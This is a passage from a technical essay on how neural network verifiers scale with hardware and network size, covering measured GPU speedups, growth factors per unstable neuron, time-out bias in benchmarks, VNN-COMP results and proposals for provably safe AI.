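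The shorter limit made little difference to some verifiers. BaDNB, for example, solved 1,188 MNIST queries within an hour each and returned errors on the remaining 1,312. It solved 1,171 of the queries within 77 seconds each, so if it had been 47 times as fast, it would have solved at most 17 more within the shorter limit. Such a benchmark can be used to compare verifiers, but it has too few queries of intermediate difficulty to show how well they scale.

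A GPU verifier can also be slower than a CPU solver on very small subproblems. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the MILP optimiser Gurobi with α,β-CROWN for the last subproblems of its search, and the verifier became ten times slower on average. The test used only a network with 384 neurons, and only three pixels could change in each of those subproblems.

### Four GPUs against one

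Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, checks whether an image keeps its label when a few pixels change to any value. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, so the search splits on which pixels change instead of on neuron states. If the label is safe whenever two particular pixels are among the five, FocusBranch can skip all 79 million sets that contain both.

An older verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, covers all the five-pixel sets with larger groups of pixels and checks each group. If a check fails, the verifier divides that group into smaller ones. The checks are independent, so several GPUs can share them with little communication.

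Deng and colleagues ran both verifiers on a server with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs and a 48-core CPU. They then repeated the experiment with one GPU, one worker and a batch size of one. The time limit was 30 minutes for nearly all queries. Before the experiment, they removed images with known counterexamples. This left 1,386 queries for eleven networks, with five or six changeable pixels in each query.

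| Properties proved, of 1,386 | One GPU | Four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CoVerD+top-t-GP, no batches in either run | 350 | 506 |
| FocusBranch, batches only with four GPUs | 425 | 1,008 |

CoVerD+top-t-GP gives the better estimate of how much three more GPUs help, because it does not use batches. In two groups of queries, it proved the same number of properties with one GPU as with four. With four GPUs, the mean time fell from 124.7 to 33.1 seconds on 19 MNIST queries and from 1,246.6 to 328.5 seconds on two Fashion-MNIST queries. If both runs proved the same properties, the speedup was about 3.8 in each group, an efficiency of about 95%. Using one worker may also have reduced the number of CPU processes that solve MILP subproblems, in which case part of the speedup would come from the extra CPU processes in the four-GPU run.

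Four GPUs proved only 45% more properties than one, even with a speedup close to four on these queries. Many of the remaining queries probably need much more than four times the computation.

The cause of FocusBranch's gain is harder to identify. The one-GPU run had no batches and examined fewer sample subproblems when planning the search, which made its plans less reliable. FocusBranch also stops immediately if it predicts a query will take more than twice the time limit, so a slower configuration attempts fewer queries.

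Comparing the two verifiers gives a rough estimate of the effect of batches. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch almost always follows the same search method as CoVerD+top-t-GP. It was 11.5 times as fast as CoVerD+top-t-GP with all parallel features switched on, and 1.1 times as fast with them switched off. If the number of GPUs affected both verifiers equally, batches made FocusBranch about ten times as fast. The batches held 400 subproblems on most of these networks, so each slot in a batch contributed far less than a separate processor would.

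The search method mattered even more on four of the fully connected networks, where FocusBranch proved 268 properties on one GPU without batching, while CoVerD+top-t-GP proved 201 on four GPUs.

The results also varied between runs. On one network, FocusBranch proved 15 properties without parallel features and CoVerD+top-t-GP proved 18. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings, FocusBranch proved 18 and CoVerD+top-t-GP proved 12. Both verifiers measure how long sample subproblems take and use these times to plan the search, so small timing differences can change the search tree. A later version of FocusBranch smooths the measurements and produced the same plan in repeated tests.

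### The measured speedups side by side

Except for the cloud experiment, these speedups are ratios of published times. These ratios assume that both runs solved the same queries or, in the third row, that the larger set of solved queries includes the smaller one. The row on batches gives the indirect estimate described above.

| Verifier | Workers | Queries | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
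| Marabou, neuron splitting | 1 to 8 cores | 34 false, TinyTaxiNet | 10.6 | 133% |
| Marabou, input splitting | 1 to 8 cores | 34 false, TinyTaxiNet | 2.5 | 32% |
| Marabou, neuron splitting | 1 to 8 cores | 141 true, TinyTaxiNet | 1.5 to 23 | 18 to 287% |
| Marabou, input splitting | 4 to over 100 cloud workers | 5 true, ACAS Xu | steady gain, no figure given | unknown |
| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 1 to 4 GPUs | 19 true, MNIST | 3.8 | 94% |
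| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 1 to 4 GPUs | 2 true, Fashion-MNIST | 3.8 | 95% |
| FocusBranch | 1 to 400 slots per GPU | true, convolutional networks | about 10 | about 3% |

The slots share the same arithmetic units, so the low efficiency in the last row does not mean that 97% of the GPU was idle.

The row on batches covers only queries that both verifiers solved, and every other row covers only queries that a small number of workers could already solve. The table therefore gives little evidence about the queries for which people would buy more hardware. Those queries may have larger trees that keep more workers busy, or splitting may make no progress on them.

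Leaving unsolved queries out of the average runtime can even make a verifier look slower with more hardware. On an MNIST network with 1,536 neurons and six changeable pixels, FocusBranch averaged 193.1 seconds with four GPUs and 124.8 seconds with one. But it proved 42 properties with four GPUs and only 19 with one, and the additional proofs raised the average.

Choosing queries because they were slow on the baseline can inflate the measured speedup. Suppose a query takes 60 minutes on average with four workers, but up to 90 when the splits are bad. An experimenter looking for hard queries is more likely to choose it after a 90-minute run. If 16 workers then take the expected 15 minutes, the measured speedup is 6, although the fourfold increase in workers accounts for only 4. The cloud experiment may have some of this bias, because Wu and colleagues selected queries by their difficulty on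 four cores.

A slow baseline is a larger problem. On the true ACAS Xu properties, the best eight-core configuration of Marabou took 53,717 seconds to complete 131 proofs, while Neurify took 1,438 seconds to complete 133 on the same hardware. Going by these totals, Marabou would have needed about 300 cores, even with perfect scaling, to match Neurify on eight.

Later improvements to Marabou had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, running each on one core. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. On those 263 queries, the new version on one core would be faster than the early version on eight cores, even if eight cores made the early version eight times as fast.

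Such improvements can also make a scaling curve look worse. If better software cut the work in the five cloud queries tenfold, each would need at most 2,880 seconds of computation. Ten workers could then finish each query in the five-minute range, which previously took a hundred workers, and the curve would probably flatten at a much lower worker count.

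## What the curves imply for much larger networks

A speedup curve for one query doesn't show how much work larger queries need. Suppose a query with 60 unstable neurons takes one worker 100,000 seconds and 100 workers 1,000 seconds. With a growth factor b of 1.05 per unstable neuron, a similar query with 120 unstable neurons needs 19 times the work, and the 100 workers finish it in about five hours. With b = 1.2, it needs 56,000 times the work, and they take 1.8 years. The speedup curve for the smaller query is the same in both cases. Marabou's cloud curve doesn't show how work grows with network size either, because its five queries all came from networks of one size.

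### Estimating the growth factor

If the verifier and the number of workers stay fixed, taking logarithms of T = t · bᵘ / P gives

log T = log(t/P) + u · log b.

Across similar queries, log T plotted against the number of unstable neurons u is then a straight line with slope log b.

The easiest way to build such a family is to keep the network and the image and enlarge the perturbation ε. Suppose three values of ε give 120, 150 and 180 unstable neurons, and the verifier needs 40, 180 and 810 subproblems. Each step of 30 neurons multiplies the count by 4.5, so b is the 30th root of 4.5, about 1.05. A larger ε also narrows the margin by which the property holds, so this b measures the effect of a larger region and overstates the effect of extra neurons alone. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, used nine values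 of ε, from 0.004 to 0.04, on each of 79 networks. This is the right kind of design, though their main analysis covers only ε = 0.012. They put the computation for the study at about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years.

The alternative is a family of networks of increasing width. Since t rises with width, the plot should then show the number of subproblems instead of seconds.

The line may also bend. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the logarithm of the number of activation patterns grew with the number of neurons, but the number of input dimensions had the most influence on running time. Geometry gives one reason. With d inputs, n neurons in the first layer cut the input space into at most

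C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For five inputs, the limit is 638 regions with 10 neurons, 21,700 with 20 and 79 million with 100. An exponential fitted to the first two values predicts about 4 · 10¹⁶ regions at 100 neurons, roughly 500 million times too many. Image classifiers get little help from this, because with 784 inputs the formula allows every combination of states for up to 784 neurons.

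The growth factor also depends on the verifier. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random logical formulas as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the software checker ESBMC solved 16 of 96 such networks, none with more than eight variables, and that true properties were the first to time out. ESBMC had the harder task of checking the floating-point program. But dedicated verifiers also differ widely. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 100 of these networks with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, while the verifier PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties.

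### How time-outs flatten the line

Suppose queries with 100, 200 and 300 unstable neurons really take 1, 100 and 10,000 seconds, so that b is 1.047. With a limit of 120 seconds, the last query times out. If the experimenter records it as 120 seconds, the first and last points give b = 1.024. A thousand workers would then seem able to handle 289 extra unstable neurons, when they can really handle 150. Leaving out time-outs has a similar effect, because more queries drop out as u rises.

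König records every unsolved query as taking 3,600 seconds, the time limit. At least one CPU verifier solved each of 1,913 queries on the MNIST networks with ReLUs, and BaBSB, an early branch-and-bound tool, solved 358 of those. BaBSB's mean time over all 1,913 was 3,241 seconds. The 1,555 queries it left unsolved contribute 90% of that mean, and they would contribute the same amount if each needed a year to solve.

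The median avoids this problem as long as fewer than half the queries time out. A better method, which statisticians use for incomplete survival data, treats each time-out as "at least 120 seconds" when fitting the line. Rerunning the experiment with a longer limit is a simple check. If b rises, the time-outs had made the original estimate of growth too low.

### One extrapolation from published data

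*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao et al., 2018) reports figures for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. One averaged 278.2 unstable neurons and took 6.43 seconds per image to solve. The other, trained to have fewer unstable neurons, averaged 101.0 and took 0.49 seconds. The first network took 13.1 times as long with 177.2 more unstable neurons, so b is about 1.015.

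These means count each time-out as 120 seconds, the time limit. The paper also lists the share of images proved robust and the share that might be robust. If the gap between them consists of time-outs, 2.87% of the images timed out on the first network and 0.05% on the second. In that case, time-outs account for more than half of the first network's mean of 6.43 seconds. The table repeats the estimate without the time-outs, and again assuming each would have taken ten times the limit. The last two columns give the time for one worker.

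| Time-outs | Mean times | b | Extra neurons for 1,000 workers | 1,000 unstable neurons | 2,000 unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.1 s and 0.43 s | 1.011 | 622 | 2.6 hours | 19 years |
| Counted as 120 s | 6.4 s and 0.49 s | 1.015 | 475 | 2.7 days | 15,000 years |
| Counted as 1,200 s | 37 s and 1.0 s | 1.020 | 341 | 2.7 years | 1.7 billion years |

The three values of b differ by less than one percent, but their predictions for a query with 2,000 unstable neurons differ by a factor of almost 100 million. With a thousand perfectly efficient workers, the query would take between a week and 1.7 million years.

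Even this range is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty from time-outs. The estimate also rests on just two networks, which were trained differently. A third network shows how much the choice of data can matter. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) lists another MNIST network with 121 unstable neurons and a mean time of 3.52 seconds, also at ε = 0.1 and with an earlier version of the same verifier. Pairing it with the smaller of the other two gives b = 1.10, and pairing it with the larger gives 1.004. Neither value is a fair estimate, because the architectures and probably the machines differ, but a forecast that mixes published tables can produce any value between them.

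Current verifiers are also much faster than this one and probably have a lower b on the same networks, so the years in the table are a poor guide to how long α,β-CROWN would take. The sensitivity to b should still carry over. Forecasting the verification time for a network several times larger than those measured requires knowing b to within a small fraction of a percent.

### Large networks that are easy and small ones that are hard

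None of these calculations uses the number of parameters. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks of identical architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, and one took about a hundred times as long to verify as the other. In the network that was faster to verify, only 121 ReLUs were unstable. Solving time followed the number of unstable ReLUs more closely than the total number of ReLUs.

The tests by Vorobyov and Ilyushin include an example in the opposite direction. α,β-CROWN proved a query on the large CIFAR-100 residual network at the root, while a query on the medium network had already produced 130 subproblems in the five rounds that the test allowed. The large network may have had few unstable neurons on its query, but they do not report the counts, and a wide margin would also explain the quick proof. One query per network is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

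Difficulty can change even if the function stays the same. Relusplitter, a tool that generates competition benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. One way to do this uses the identity

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

If z ranges from 1 to 3, a ReLU with input z is stable. Setting c = 2 replaces it with two unstable ReLUs that together produce the same value. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but a verifier that encloses each neuron separately now has two relaxation errors to remove.

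The number of inputs that can vary matters as well. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| NN4Sys, database and video systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| cGAN, image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
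| CORA, image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers control the image, and the queries restrict those to small ranges. The CORA classifiers are far smaller, yet 27 of their queries remained open. (The parameter counts are themselves uncertain. The table puts the CIFAR-100 networks at under 4 million parameters, while the 95 MB of weights that Vorobyov and Ilyushin report for the large one would be about 24 million at four bytes each.)

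Another verifier, NNV, claimed to prove 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at most 171 can be true and at least 19 of NNV's claims were wrong. NNV's developers say that one of its methods scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. If NNV used that method here, its higher total includes probabilistic guarantees, which are weaker than proofs.

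### The largest networks in the competitions

The largest network that Kaulen and colleagues list is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, each of which depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. A change to one pixel can affect only 576 of them, and the rest stay constant. The benchmark thus includes queries that may involve few unstable neurons even though the network is huge.

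Most of the other properties also require an output to stay correct under small changes to the input. Some require an output to rise whenever a certain input rises, or a power-grid model to respect physical limits. Time limits are short because each benchmark may take at most six hours in total. The CIFAR-100 queries, for example, had 100 seconds each on a single GPU. Verifiers would presumably solve more of them with longer limits.

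A seventh competition followed in Lisbon in 2026. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its aim as an objective comparison of scalability and speed, again on standard cloud hardware.

The language model Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. It is more closely related to the vision transformers in the 2025 competition than to VGGNet16. Those transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, so Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large.

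The computation needed for verification isn't proportional to the number of parameters, but a rough count of neurons is no more encouraging. Suppose a language model has 100 layers with 50,000 neurons each and reads 1,000 tokens (word fragments), so that it computes 5 billion neuron values. If a change to the input makes 1% of them unstable, u is 50 million. To keep the search below a million subproblems, b would have to be under 1.0000003. A model could come close to this only if almost none of its unstable neurons affected the proof.

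### Training, better bounds and faster hardware

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues penalize neurons whose input range, from l to u, includes zero. Their penalty, −tanh(1 + l·u), is high when l and u have opposite signs. It is 0.76 for a range from −1 to 2, and −0.995 for a range from 1 to 2. Training therefore pushes each neuron towards staying either on or off for all the relevant inputs.

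The second network in the extrapolation was trained this way. Its test accuracy was slightly lower than the first network's (98.68% versus 98.94%), but the verifier proved robustness for more of the images (94.33% versus 91.58%).

Under the worst-case bound that Zhou and colleagues give in *Clip-and-Verify*, removing 177 unstable ReLUs could shrink the search by a factor of up to about 10⁵³. Solving time fell only 13-fold, evidently because the verifier never had to split most of those neurons.

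Newer methods make the bounds part of training. Interval-bound training steers the network towards weights that let even interval arithmetic give useful ranges, and set-based training passes a whole set of inputs through the network at each step. The CORA benchmark includes networks trained by both methods as well as ordinary ones. The α,β-CROWN team also trains controllers with branch-and-bound in the training loop.

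Verifiers have improved too. The first ACAS Xu experiments took from seconds to days per query, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and one of them, nnenum, ran without a GPU. Hardware improved far less over those years than running times did on the slowest queries. But the networks stayed the same size, so this shows progress on a fixed problem. The newest improvement is smaller. *Clip-and-Verify*, by α,β-CROWN's developers, reports that its clipping method cuts running time by more than half on one class of control problems, which is equivalent to doubling the hardware once.

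The extrapolation above implies that each doubling of hardware would let exact verification handle 34 to 62 more unstable neurons. If speed doubled every two years, the gain over a decade would be between 170 and 310 neurons. By comparison, the stability training of 2018 removed 177 unstable neurons in one step.

### What pushes the cost back up

A loss of 0.26 percentage points on MNIST, one of the easiest image datasets, does not show how much accuracy such training would lose on harder tasks. The vision transformers in the competition had accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21% on CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers exceed 95%. Their small size explains part of the gap and robust training probably explains another part, but the benchmark does not measure the two effects separately. A language model that lost this much accuracy would have little commercial use, even if it were easy to verify.

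The regions in solved queries are also small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, where a robot's camera moves or turns slightly, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries, but the range of motion can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. At that size, covering one metre of movement takes 50,000 queries, covering ten degrees of rotation takes 20,000, and covering every combination of the two takes a billion. Larger regions would require fewer queries, but each would have more unstable neurons.

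Attention layers, the central part of a transformer, add a different difficulty because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y vary over ranges of width v and w, the best linear bounds on the product xy can be wrong by up to v·w/4. Splitting the range of x in half halves this error, but repeated splitting never removes it. The search tree therefore has no maximum depth, unlike a tree of ReLU splits, and the number of unstable ReLUs no longer measures the difficulty. The competition benchmark uses transformers reduced to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaces the usual normalisation step with a simpler one.

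Finally, someone has to write down the property to be verified. The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human, and medical assistants that must recognise risky questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The property requires a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons to give the right answer throughout a box around the vectors of some rephrased sentences. α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 queries, proving 433 and refuting 647. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the vectors. A box can also contain points that match no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. It can miss rephrasings that nobody generated, so a proof may not cover the sentence a real user types.

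### Proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want proofs of safety for AI systems far more capable than these classifiers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The verifier may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out, and the proof may concern a simpler component that controls what the larger system can do, so the proposal does not depend on running branch-and-bound over a trillion parameters. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to find the proofs, and perhaps to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary programs that are easier to verify.

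Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding it, but the checker still has to read the whole proof. If the proof is a search tree with 10¹⁵ leaves, the checker has to check every leaf, even if an AI guessed every split correctly. The plan therefore works only if short proofs exist. They do for the family of paired neurons used earlier to calculate a growth factor, where one added inequality per pair replaces the whole search tree. An AI that could find such inequalities in real networks would help more than any number of workers. But some true properties probably have no short proof, and these may include the ones that matter for safety.

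Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes the plan on grounds that don't depend on how fast networks can be verified. He argues that the most serious threats, such as engineered pathogens, involve physical systems too complex to model in the necessary detail, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time, since an AI able to do so might already be dangerous.

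The cersyve benchmark shows the approach working at a small scale. It joins a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety certificate into one network, and tests whether the certificate holds over the whole range of states. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries in 2025. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the system models have two to six variables. Dalrymple and colleagues would need models with vastly more variables. A designer can keep a controller small, but Dickson argues that the outside world cannot be simplified in the same way.
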